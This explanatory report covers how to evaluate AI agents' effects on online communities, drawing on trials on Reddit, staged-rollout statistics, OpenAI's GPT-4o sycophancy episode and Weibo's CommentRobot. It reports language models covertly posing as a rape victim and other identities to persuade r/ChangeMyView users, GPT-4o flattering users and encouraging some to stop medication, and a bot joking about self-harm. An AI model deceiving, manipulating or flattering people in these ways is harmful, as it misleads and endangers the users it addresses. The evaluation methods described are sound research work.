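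The trial also can't show what award-giving bots do to a community, because it randomised contributions rather than communities. It gave about 2,170 awards over some nine months, which is less than one a day in each of the 12 communities. At that rate, the awards probably had little influence on people who didn't get one, so the comparison between individuals is fairly clean. But no community experienced a bot that gives awards to everybody. Extra votes for one member's posts may also have come at the expense of another's, leaving the community's total unchanged. To measure the effect on a community, an evaluator would have to give the bot to some communities and not to others.

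### Undisclosed agents on r/ChangeMyView

Oda and colleagues didn't ask participants for consent, and the account they presented as human was automated, like the bot. An ethics board had approved the study. The researchers describe the deception as mild and say that collecting more data would be hard to justify because the awards brought no clear benefit. A few months before they started, researchers at the University of Zurich had gone much further.

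On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team had language models join these arguments without telling anybody. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the team compared three kinds of comment. Generic comments responded to the post. Personalised ones also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies and published the one that a model judged best.

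Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. Of these, 43% included a first-person claim to an identity or personal experience. In one, the model posed as a rape victim, and in another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users* quotes an instruction that falsely told the models that users had given informed consent.

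The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know somebody may be trying to persuade them, so a study with consent couldn't show what a malicious operator might achieve. They said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the community's rules. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that they also called the volume negligible, at 10 to 15 comments a day out of about 7,000. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

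The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. In their announcement to members, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they said they would have refused permission. They objected to the secret profiling and to the team's switch from values-based arguments to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. They also objected on behalf of the community as a whole: "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

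The Decoder reports that personalised comments did best in the draft results, changing the poster's mind 18% of the time. Even if that figure is right, it describes people who had asked for counterarguments, and a delta doesn't show whether they still held the new view a week later. Outsiders also can't check the comparison properly, because the released comments have no labels for the three conditions.

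The study provides almost no evidence about effects on the community. It had no matching community without agents, and the agents wrote about 0.2% of the comments. The researchers' defence that this volume was negligible may well be right, but so small a volume can't show what would happen if agents wrote 20%. The study also didn't measure whether people who might have replied held back because an agent had already made a good case.

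The biggest effect on the community may have come from members learning about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asking whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Any change in trust would have been a group-level effect worth measuring, but the researchers hadn't surveyed members' trust beforehand and had no comparison community.

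### A trial run with moderators

In 2016, J. Nathan Matias ran a trial on Reddit with the help of r/science, a community that had 13.5 million subscribers. Its moderators wanted to know whether displaying their rules would prevent abuse or scare people off. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes how, over 29 days, software placed a short statement of the rules at the top of some of 2,190 discussions and not others. An ethics board at MIT reviewed the study, and Matias told the community about it afterwards. The full paper came out in 2019.

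One outcome was whether moderators removed a newcomer's comment. Moderators who knew which discussions displayed the rules might have judged comments there differently, so they changed their page's code to hide the message from themselves. Testers of an agent should do the same where they can, for example by having people rate the tone of posts without knowing which forum each post came from.

Displaying the rules increased newcomers' comments by 70% on average and raised the chance that a comment followed the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%. This probably made more work for the moderators, even though a larger share of comments followed the rules. For every 100 newcomer comments posted without the rules displayed, moderators would have removed about 48. With the rules displayed, there would have been 170 comments and about 67 removals. Matias notes that the total number of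 removals may have risen. It is also unclear from the trial whether displaying the rules made people behave better or attracted better-behaved people.

Randomising discussions gave Matias far more units than a trial of whole communities could have had. There were about eight newcomer comments per discussion, so with a ρ of 0.05 the design effect would be only about 1.4 if all discussions were the same size. It would actually be higher, because a few discussions were much larger than the rest. But discussions within one community aren't separate. Someone who reads the rules in one thread may follow them in the next, which would make the measured effect too small. Randomising discussions wouldn't work for an agent that changes what members expect of each other across a whole forum, because its effects would spread to the discussions used for comparison.

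Nobody could have collected individual consent from everyone who might comment on r/science. The moderators agreed on the community's behalf, the message was true, and everyone could see it. CivilServant, the project Matias founded, offers other communities similar terms in its invitation *Reddit Mods*. Moderators help plan the experiment, can stop it at any time, and must keep it open to their members throughout. The r/ChangeMyView moderators have also helped with many studies, and told Retraction Watch they are happy to do so when researchers approach them first.

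Permission from moderators is not enough, because a moderator may like an agent that members hate. If a trial gives the agent to a whole forum, members who object can avoid its effects only by leaving. Hiding the agent's posts from them would help, but other members would still respond to those posts. Evaluators should therefore tell members about the trial before it starts, give them a way to object, and include in the trial's results anybody who leaves because of the agent.

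Asking permission also affects which forums take part. If evaluators invite 100 forums and the 40 most enthusiastic accept, randomly choosing which of those 40 get the agent still gives a fair comparison, but the result may overstate how well the agent would do in the 60 that refused. Evaluators should treat the refusals as evidence and report how many forums refused and why, since some of them may get the agent anyway after release.

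### Whether disclosure changes the effect

The Zurich researchers were right that disclosure can matter, but a developer testing a product usually has a different question from theirs. If the agent will be labelled after release, the developer needs to know how a community responds to a labelled agent, which a secret trial would not measure. Secrecy is relevant to studying covert manipulation, or members who let an agent write for them without saying so.

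The evidence on how much labels matter is mixed. In Oda and colleagues' trial, people were less likely to thank a bot than an apparent human. The bot's lottery award reduced activity compared with no award, but the label may not have been the cause, because the researchers report no significant difference between the bot's award and the same award from the human-looking account. Vuk and colleagues found that their bot widened the range of arguments in a discussion even when it was labelled as AI. Velez and colleagues' comparison of covert and open persuasion doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because participants always knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the two versions also differed in how much they discussed the subject.

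Labelling an agent as an AI could matter more over months than in a short experiment. Gardeners who know that an agent answers most of the questions on their forum may stop answering themselves. If they take the agent for an unusually helpful member, they may try to befriend it, and their forum might look healthier than the labelled one until somebody finds out that the member is an AI.

Evaluators can study the effects of labelling agents without deceiving people who haven't agreed to it. Members of forums built for a trial could consent to a month in which some accounts may be agents, and learn afterwards which ones were. The evaluators would randomly choose which forums see labels on the agents' accounts. Participants would be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect of a well-hidden agent, but it could still show whether labels change who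 replies to whom.

Members will also know that they are in a trial, and may behave better because of it. Evaluators can make the comparison fairer by giving the forums without the agent the same notice and surveys. This doesn't help if members of both groups become so polite that they stop quarrelling, because the trial then can't show whether the agent affects quarrels. As a check, evaluators can, with permission, compare what people write during the trial with what they write elsewhere, as Oswald and colleagues did.

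## Releasing in stages and measuring at each stage

After a successful trial in 40 forums, a developer can release the agent to everyone else in a staged rollout, giving it to a growing share of users or communities and deciding before each increase whether to continue. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, give the example of LinkedIn, which might raise the share of users with a new feature from 1% to 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% over five days.

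| | Who has the agent | What the evaluator can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A/B test | A random subset, at one share | Users with non-users |
| Limited preview | Invited people or volunteers | Very little, since volunteers differ from other users |
| Staged rollout | A growing share, ideally chosen at random | The same community at several shares |
| Monitoring after full release | Everybody | The present with the past |

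An early stage is a pre-deployment test because most of the intended users don't have the agent yet, though any harm to the members who do have it is already real. The stage counts as a test only if the results might lead the developer to decide against giving the agent to more users, which can't happen if the share of users goes up on a fixed schedule regardless of the results.

### Forecasting full release

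Cortez and colleagues use the early stages to forecast what will happen when everybody has the agent. The evaluator measures the average outcome over all members, users and non-users alike, before release and again at each stage. The evaluator then fits a polynomial curve to these averages and extends it to the point where 100% of members have the agent. Unlike graph clustering, the method needs no record of who talks to whom.

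The curve is a polynomial because of how members influence one another. Suppose each friend who uses the agent changes a gardener's posting by a fixed amount. If members get the agent at random, the average number of friends who have it grows in proportion to the share *p*, so average posting follows a straight line. Now suppose a gardener stops answering questions only if two particular friends both have the agent. The probability of that is *p* × *p*, which adds a *p*² term. In general, the degree of the polynomial is the size of the largest set of people whose use of the agent matters in combination. A quadratic curve allows for pairs but not trios, and fitting it takes three measurements, including the one before release.

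Here is a made-up example. A large gardening network has an activity score of 100 before release, 101 when 10% of members have the agent, and 101.6 when 20% do. Both stages look beneficial. But the second 10% of members added less than the first, and the quadratic that passes through all three points is

F(p) = 100 + 12p − 20p²

At full release, F(1) = 100 + 12 − 20 = 92. According to this curve, activity peaks when 30% of members have the agent and drops below its original level once more than 60% do.

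If the last measurement had been 101.8 instead of 101.6, the curve would be 100 + 11p − 10p², and the forecast would be 101. A difference of 0.2 at the second stage therefore decides whether the agent seems to harm the network or help it. The reason is easier to see when the forecast is written in terms of the three measurements:

Forecast = 36 × (score at 0%) − 80 × (score at 10%) + 45 × (score at 20%)

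An error of 0.2 in the last score moves the forecast by 45 × 0.2 = 9 points. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.1, which would be excellent for a forum, the forecast has a standard error of about 10 points. The evaluator can conclude that encouraging results at two stages are compatible with a bad outcome, but not that activity will fall to 92.

Larger stages make the forecast much more precise. With measurements at 0%, 25% and 50%, the weights are 3, −8 and 6, and the same errors in the scores produce a standard error of about 1 in the forecast. But half the network then has the agent before anyone has a usable forecast.

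Adding more small stages doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator also fits a more complicated curve. LinkedIn's schedule gives six measurements, enough to fit a polynomial of degree five, but the last measurement then has a weight of about 8,000 in the forecast. Cortez and colleagues recommend a low degree when the right one is unknown. A low degree makes the forecast steadier, but the forecast can still understate harm. In the example, fitting a straight line gives a forecast of about 108, the most optimistic of all.

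More modestly, the developer can use the curves to predict just the next stage. At 40%, the first quadratic predicts a score of 101.6, the second 102.8 and the straight line about 103. The developer can go to 40%, see which prediction was closest, and fit the curve again before going further.

Cortez and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks. It gave the right answer on average, while a simple comparison of users with non-users was wrong no matter how large the network was. But they generated the simulated outcomes with the kind of polynomial the method assumes, and left out measurement error. The test therefore confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a real forum.

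### Thresholds

Suppose members keep answering questions until a third of the people they know use the agent, and then stop. At shares of 10% and 20%, hardly anyone has reached that point, so the scores might all be 100, and a curve fitted to them would forecast 100 at full release. Better statistics wouldn't help, because the data don't show what happens at higher shares.

A threshold depends on everyone in a member's circle at once. If 30 people influence a member, the polynomial may need degree 30, and fitting it would then take 31 measurements. Cortez and colleagues say their assumption generally excludes both thresholds and saturation, where additional users eventually stop making a difference.

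Tipping points and changes of direction are both plausible in communities. The experiments on conventions found tipping points, and in Chen and colleagues' tangram groups, agreement rose, fell and recovered as the share of agents grew. A good forecast from the first 20% is therefore a reason to try 40%, but weak support for going straight to everybody.

### Seasons, novelty and slow change

The forecast also depends on nothing else changing between stages. In the example, a cold week that lowered activity by 0.2 would change the forecast from 101 to 92. Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating such shifts from people whom the rollout hasn't affected yet, but on a forum where everybody reads the same threads, it may already have affected everyone.

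Strong time trends cause problems for other methods too. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) tries to estimate a treatment's effect from how outcomes change over time, using an experiment with messages about voting. For a purely factual message, which had a weak effect, the estimates were too high because the method couldn't separate the effect from a strong time trend. A message that also showed what other people had done had a stronger effect, and the estimates for it were better.

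If there are many separate forums, the developer can stage the rollout by forum in random order. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every forum eventually gets the agent, but during the rollout the evaluator can compare forums that have it with forums that are still waiting. Comparing them in the same month helps separate the agent's effects from seasonal changes.

This design can still mislead if the agent's effects grow over time. Suppose ten forums get the agent in January, ten more in February and ten more in March, while another ten wait. In each forum, the agent lowers weekly posting by 0.2 posts per member in the first month, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third. If an evaluator averages over all the months in which forums had the agent, the estimated loss is 0.33 posts per member. By March, the loss in the January forums is 0.6 and may still be growing. The average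 is lower because most of the data come from forums' first two months with the agent.

It is safer to report the effect separately for the first month, the second month and so on. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026), which studies stepped-wedge trials of several treatments at once, finds that assuming an immediate effect can make a trial look much more informative than it is. Leaving out the first months after each start helps when effects are delayed but discards useful data when they aren't.

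Novelty causes the opposite error, in which an effect is large at first and then fades. Members may reply to an agent's posts because they have never seen one before. Scarcity can also inflate an early effect. *When Influencers Delegate Replies* studied the rollout of a feature that lets an AI agent answer comments on an influencer's behalf. People who received such a reply commented more on the influencer's later posts, and the increase was larger when the same post had fewer AI replies. If the first gardeners to get a reply from an agent are pleased because it is rare, their pleasure may fade after full release, even if the replies stay just as good.

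A five-day schedule, like the one in the LinkedIn example, can reveal crashes and obvious abuse. It is much too short to find out whether gardeners stop reporting back on the advice they got, because finding that out takes a growing season.

### When the waiting forums are no longer untouched

As a rollout proceeds, the forums that don't have the agent yet become worse comparisons. Their members hear about the agent, visit forums that have it, or start using a similar assistant. Moderators who know the agent will arrive in March may stop recruiting volunteers in January. If posting then falls in these forums as well as in those with the agent, the agent's effect looks smaller than it is.

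The last stage reaches the most people but leaves no forums without the agent for comparison. The developer can avoid this by withholding the agent from a few randomly chosen forums for some months after the others get it. Four forums out of 40 won't give a precise estimate of the agent's effect, but they can show whether a general decline began before or after the agent arrived.

On a single large network, the developer could raise the share to 50% or more inside a few clusters that have little contact with the rest. The developer could then measure effects at high shares without exposing most members, as long as little influence spreads between clusters. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) studies designs that combine staging with clusters.

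### OpenAI's sycophancy update

A rollout protects people only if the developer measures the right things and acts on the results. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed this before release.

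OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

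A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test recorded ratings, preferences and usage, and people often give good ratings to flattery. It was also short compared with how long people use ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and monitored the results over the weekend. By then the update had reached all its intended users, in a product that had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. So although the share of users with the update grew in steps, the main measurement came after full release. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

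OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems, including problems with personality and reliability, could now block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results were good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates. This limited preview can collect detailed complaints, but people who volunteer to try unfinished models may not react as others do.

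This case involved individual users talking to ChatGPT alone, and OpenAI measured nothing about groups, so it bears on group effects only by analogy. Members of a forum could also give an agent high ratings while it does harm, and the harm would be harder to notice because it might fall on people who never rated the agent. Long-serving moderators are the nearest equivalent of the expert testers, and a developer should ask them before each new stage whether anything feels wrong.

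### What withdrawal doesn't undo

OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but that didn't reverse anything users had already done on the new model's advice. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that the April update had encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. They contrast this with accounts, from about the same time, of people developing spiritual delusions in long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the update couldn't be the whole cause, and rolling it back couldn't fully solve the problem.

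Cortez and colleagues similarly distinguish treatments that a platform can remove, such as a new interface, from those it can't take back, such as an advertisement that people have seen. Only some of the effects of an agent on a forum can be undone. The developer can delete its account, but the three experts who left because it answered faster may not return, and members won't go back and post the questions they asked it in private. If members have stopped trusting that they are talking to people, removing the agent may not restore that trust.

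During a rollout, developers can test whether the agent's effects are reversible by switching it off in some of the early forums, chosen at random. Suppose 30% of newcomers stay in forums that have never had the agent and 24% stay in forums that have it. If 26% stay in the switched-off forums three months later, removing the agent has recovered only a third of the loss, and the developer has learned this before most forums have received the agent. Developers should stop a rollout at a lower level of harm when the harm persists after the agent is removed than when it disappears with the agent.

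Measuring norms after an agent is withdrawn requires care, because a change in people's behaviour may only reflect the changed situation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used a design that could be adapted for this. People first played a cooperation game in groups, some of which had a member labelled as an AI, and then made decisions one-on-one. This let the researchers examine whether a norm of cooperation carried over once the group was gone. They also asked participants what they thought others did and approved of.

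### CommentRobot and releases that nobody randomised

Companies often release an agent without random assignment, so researchers have to find a comparison afterwards. Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, has an AI account called CommentRobot that writes public comments on users' posts. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov studied its effects using more than 106,000 posts from January 2024.

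Users could call the bot by mentioning its name, but it lacked the capacity to answer everyone. Gao puts the response rate at about 40% in Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025). Posts that mentioned the bot but got no answer make a fairly good comparison group, because the people who wrote them also wanted a comment. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. The additional discussion was often between people, not with the bot.

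The bot tended to favour less active users, though, so the posts it commented on could have differed from the others anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore also used instrumental variables, which affect whether a post gets a bot comment but don't otherwise influence its popularity. One was the number of other people calling the bot within the same minute or so, since a busy bot is less likely to answer. These estimates pointed in the same direction but were more than ten times as large on the study's logarithmic scale, which is hard to believe. They support the claim that the bot increased engagement, but don't establish how large the increase was.

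In a separate randomised experiment, 348 active Weibo users saw posts with no comment, a comment by a person or a comment by the bot. They said they were about as willing to engage after a bot's comment as after a person's, and more willing than after no comment. These were stated intentions, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than about the direction of the effect.

People who got a bot comment didn't post more overall, despite the extra engagement with their posts. They wrote more posts about or to the bot, so if their total really stayed level, they must have written slightly less about everything else. An evaluator who counted only comments and likes would have reported a more active community.

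Even the engagement result doesn't show that Weibo as a whole became livelier. As with the Reddit awards, some posts may have gained attention at the expense of others. The main comparison also covers people who had asked for a comment, so it provides little evidence about people who got one uninvited. Gao recommends directing the bot towards active users, because they and their followers respond most. That may well raise total engagement, but it would also give more attention to people who already get a lot of it.

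Weibo could have learned more with almost no extra effort. The bot had to leave most requests unanswered, so Weibo could have chosen at random which ones to answer. To study effects on communities, it could have randomly assigned different response rates to fan groups or other circles that had little contact with each other.

### Reports from the people affected

Engagement figures also did not show how recipients felt about some of CommentRobot's remarks. Weibo users set up the "Robert Victims Alliance", named after the bot's nickname, to share screenshots of their encounters with it. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,946 submissions from 2024 and reported that the group had over 390,000 members.

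An automated tool gave the bot's comments low average scores for toxicity and insult. The researchers then read a sample by hand, focusing on cases where the user had been upset. They found jokes that made light of self-harm, and exaggerated praise that people took as mockery. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) reproduces a case in which someone wrote that they would soon be lying in their grave and the bot replied "Good good good". Others in the Alliance found the bot warm or funny. People choose what to submit, and strange or hurtful comments make better screenshots, so the collection can't show how common such comments were, but it does show a kind of harm that neither the toxicity scores nor the counts of likes had revealed.

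Dai and colleagues propose making such reports a regular part of evaluation. In their proposal, called aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular AI system describe their experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. They base this on the American reporting system for vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since some people get it anyway. A rate above normal is a warning sign. After the COVID-19 vaccines came out, doctors noticed individual cases, and later analysis of the combined reports indicated that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

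Answering each complaint separately isn't enough. Dai and colleagues describe a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau database that passes complaints to banks, which have to respond. As far as Dai and colleagues know, the bureau has never taken wider action because of patterns in the data, although academics have found some worrying ones.

In the sycophancy case, individual complaints accumulated on social media. Flattery affected nearly everybody and was easy to make fun of, so the complaints spread until OpenAI couldn't miss them. A forum that slowly goes quiet is less entertaining to post about. A reporting system for group effects would also have to accept reports from people who don't use the agent and from people who have left the community. A form that asks only about "your conversation with the agent" would exclude a gardener whose questions other people no longer answer.

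Reports are biased in other ways too. Some people complain more readily than others, many won't know that they can, and a determined group can flood the system. A staged rollout makes some of this easier to handle because forums without the agent provide a baseline rate of complaints. If the developer offers the same form in every forum, and 12 in 1,000 members say they feel ignored where the agent is present but only 5 in 1,000 where it isn't, the difference deserves investigation. Members could still be complaining more because they have an agent to blame, so the next step would be to measure replies between people directly.

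Who collects the reports also matters. A developer can fix a fault fastest, but can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside organisation can bring publicity or legal pressure, but it sees only what people send in and may run out of money. Forum moderators can't change the agent, but they know their members and may be able to switch it off. A hospital that gathers its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool is in a similar position.

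## Which group effects should stop a release, and who decides

A good trial or rollout can establish that an agent changed a forum, and roughly by how much, but not whether the change is harmful. Measures of norm drift, polarisation and exclusion detect change, and even a large change may not be damage.

### Changes that may not be harms

Suppose the gardening forum has always been rude, and members tell beginners to go and read a book. A year after an agent starts softening drafts, people are polite even when they write without it. This is large, lasting norm drift, and most people would welcome it. A few veterans might object that bluntness saved time and that kind answers make bad news, such as a dead tree, harder to recognize. An evaluator can check the second claim by asking people whether they understood the advice they got, but can't determine by measurement how much clarity is worth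 giving up for a friendlier forum.

Suppose half the forum believes that planting by the phases of the moon improves the crop, half knows that it doesn't, and an agent persuades everybody that it does. The variance of opinion falls to zero, and the two camps start replying to each other again. All the measures of polarisation improve, although half the members have swapped a true belief for a false one. An evaluator therefore has to measure accuracy too, at least on questions that have a correct answer.

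The hardest case is an agent that helps some members and drives out others. It answers beginners within a minute, and 36 of the year's 100 newcomers stay instead of 30. But six more veterans leave than would have left without it, because nobody needs their help any more. The forum has as many members as it would have had without the agent, so the membership total hides both changes. Whether the result is worthwhile depends partly on facts, such as what the six veterans knew about the local soil, and partly on whether the forum exists to teach beginners or to give experts company.

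### Possible standards

The community's own rules are the obvious place to start, since members know them and there is little excuse for releasing an agent that breaks them. But these rules mostly cover conduct, and few forums have one about whether newcomers stay or veterans feel useful. Some communities also have bad rules, and an agent could cause harm by following them.

Another standard is members' considered approval, meaning whether they approve of the change after seeing the evidence and having time to argue about it. This works well for the rudeness case, where most of the people affected are among those answering, but less well when the people who were harmed have left or never managed to join. The agent can also influence what members approve of. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system changes the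 values by which people later judge it. For example, members who have spent a year with an agent may approve of a quiet forum because they have forgotten what a busy one was like.

Evaluators can partly check for this by asking members before the trial which changes they would accept, then asking again afterwards. If the answers shift only in forums with the agent, the agent has probably influenced what members find acceptable. The later answers aren't necessarily worse, since people can learn from experience, but the developer shouldn't quietly use whichever set is more flattering.

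Rights protect people whose interests a majority would willingly sacrifice. If an agent drives away members who write in a second language, everyone else's approval doesn't make that acceptable. But rights don't settle most of the difficult cases. On a gardening forum, for example, nobody has a right to an answer, and longtime members have no right to have others need their help.

Welfare, or how well people's lives go, covers more. It includes the reader who finds a thread next year and the neighbour whose garden suffers from the forum's false advice. It also explains what is wrong with the agreement about the moon, which members may approve of because they don't know it is false. But welfare is hard to measure, and a total can hide a serious loss to a few people.

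These standards can be combined. Rights can rule out some effects, even popular ones, and serious harm to anyone's welfare, including outsiders', can rule out others. Members can then decide about the rest, including how polite they want to be. People will still disagree about where the boundaries lie. Großmann points out that a proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process moves the problem to deciding which process is fair. But people who disagree about manners can often agree on a voting procedure.

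The developer should choose the standard, like the formula for polarisation, before seeing results. Großmann similarly argues that in alignment, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended if no target was fixed in advance.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The usual statistical test assumes that the agent has no effect and returns "no significant difference" unless the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. This is reasonable for a scientist who wants to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, but it is backwards as a safety rule because a trial too small to detect anything would clear every agent.

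A better rule is to set a margin before the test, which is the largest worsening that will be accepted. The agent passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, for example to check that a more convenient drug isn't much worse than the standard one.

Suppose the margin for newcomer retention is 2 percentage points. The trial estimates a fall of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1. The fall is only half a standard error from zero, so it isn't close to significant. To apply the margin, the evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% bound, which is roughly the worst change that the data leave plausible:

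Bound = −0.5 − 1.645 × 1 ≈ −2.1

This is beyond −2, so the agent doesn't pass. Other results, also made up, show how far the two rules can diverge:

| Estimated change | Standard error | Significant fall? | One-sided 95% bound | Passes a margin of 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 1 | No | −2.1 | No |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | No | −1.3 | Yes |
| −1 | 0.4 | Yes | −1.7 | Yes |
| −3 | 3 | No | −7.9 | No |

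If the estimate is −1 with a standard error of 0.4, the agent almost certainly does some harm, but less than the forum said it would accept. If the estimate is −3 with a standard error of 3, the ordinary test would not detect an effect, although the true fall could be nearly 8 points.

An agent can fail the test without being harmful. If the estimate is −0.5 and the standard error is 1, the developer should collect more data. If the estimate were −4 with the same standard error, even the optimistic bound would be −4 + 1.645 ≈ −2.4, and the developer should change the agent instead of running a bigger trial.

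Choosing the margin is a value judgement, and people can make it more easily in numbers of members than in percentages. If a forum gets 500 newcomers a year, a 2-point margin is ten people, and moderators can say whether they would give up ten newcomers a year for what the agent does. They should also insist on comparing each new version with forums that have no agent. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, ten updates could each lower retention by 1 point and pass, for a total drop of 10 points.

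### Several outcomes at once

An evaluator might measure other outcomes besides retention. Suppose there are ten statistically independent outcomes, and the developer stops the release if any of them shows a significant fall at the 5% level. A harmless agent would then be stopped about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

If the agent must pass a margin on all ten outcomes, one that breaches even a single margin has at most a 5% chance of getting through, but the rule can also block most harmless agents. A harmless agent with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 0.8¹⁰ = 11% chance of passing all ten, compared with 51% for three. It therefore makes sense to let only a few outcomes block a release, and to investigate bad results on the others.

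Groups of members can also need separate margins. In the example of the beginners and the veterans, the agent would pass a margin on total membership but might fail one on veterans' departures. Separate margins give each group something close to a veto, which can block an agent that helps many people a lot and harms a few slightly. If members are willing to accept such a trade, they can agree on the terms beforehand, for instance that up to three extra veterans may leave if at least ten more newcomers stay.

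### False alarms and delay

Showing that an agent's effect is within a margin takes a lot of data. In the retention example, where the standard error is 1, an agent with no effect would pass only about 64% of the time. The 40-forum trial with 200 newcomers per forum would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and such an agent would pass it only 14% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require a standard error of about 0.8, and so roughly 20 times as many forums, unless the evaluator found a better way to reduce the noise.

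Delaying a release also harms people. If an agent would correctly answer 300 questions a month that nobody else answers, three more months of testing would leave 900 questions unanswered. Members may also start using another company's assistant that nobody has tested on the forum either.

A simple calculation helps to compare the two mistakes. Let *B* be what the forum loses by keeping out a harmless agent, *H* what it loses by letting in a harmful one, and *p* the probability that the agent is harmful. Releasing it is better on average when

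p × H < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + H)

If the harm (*H*) would be nine times as bad as the delay (*B*), the developer should release the agent only if the probability of harm, *p*, is below 10%. If switching the agent off would undo enough of the harm that *H* is no bigger than *B*, the limit rises to at least 50%. Harm that would remain after the agent is switched off therefore calls for a stricter limit.

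Nobody knows *B*, *H* or *p* exactly, and the formula also treats the losses as falling on one person. In practice, the developer bears much of the loss from delay and members bear most of the harm, so it matters a great deal who weighs these losses.

### Who should be responsible

The case for making the developer responsible is that only the developer can change the model. It can also see patterns that no single forum can, such as the same newcomers failing to get into a hundred communities that all use its agent. One good trial by the developer could serve thousands of forums, which makes more sense than having each forum run its own. And a developer that has to answer for the damage has a reason to look for it.

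But developers often sell a model to another company, which turns it into an agent. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, argue that these deploying companies have had too little attention. They choose what the agent is for, how much it does without asking, and which safeguards it has. The tangram experiment supports this, since a few lines of instructions were enough to change the agents' effect on a group. Simons and colleagues explain that most governance has focused on developers because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, which governments can detect and restrict. That makes developers easier to regulate, but it doesn't make them more responsible for what a customer builds. Simons and colleagues also cite Langdon Winner's observation that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology,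 and the deploying company is usually the one that introduces the agent to a particular community.

The platform that hosts the community has the best tools, because it holds the logs, can assign the agent to communities at random, and can switch it off everywhere in minutes. If five companies' agents are active on one forum, the platform may be the only one able to see their combined effect. The platform also profits from the communities it hosts, so it is fair to expect it to look after them.

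A community's members have a much stronger claim than anyone else to decide how polite they should be or whether they would rather keep their longtime members. They live with the result, know what the forum is for, notice when something feels wrong, and lose the most if a developer misjudges their preferences. Having better data is not enough reason for an outsider to overrule them on such matters.

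No single party could do the whole job. A volunteer moderator can't run a trial in 800 forums, a two-person deploying company probably can't either, and a platform funded by advertising may profit from an agent that causes arguments. It would be more practical to give each party the duties it can carry out. The developer would test the model and report the results, the deploying company would test the finished agent with its real instructions, and the platform would provide random assignment, data and a way to turn the agent off. The community would set the margins and be able to refuse. With the work divided, everyone may assume somebody else has checked, so each stage of a release still needs one named person to decide whether it goes ahead.

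### How Wikipedia approves bots

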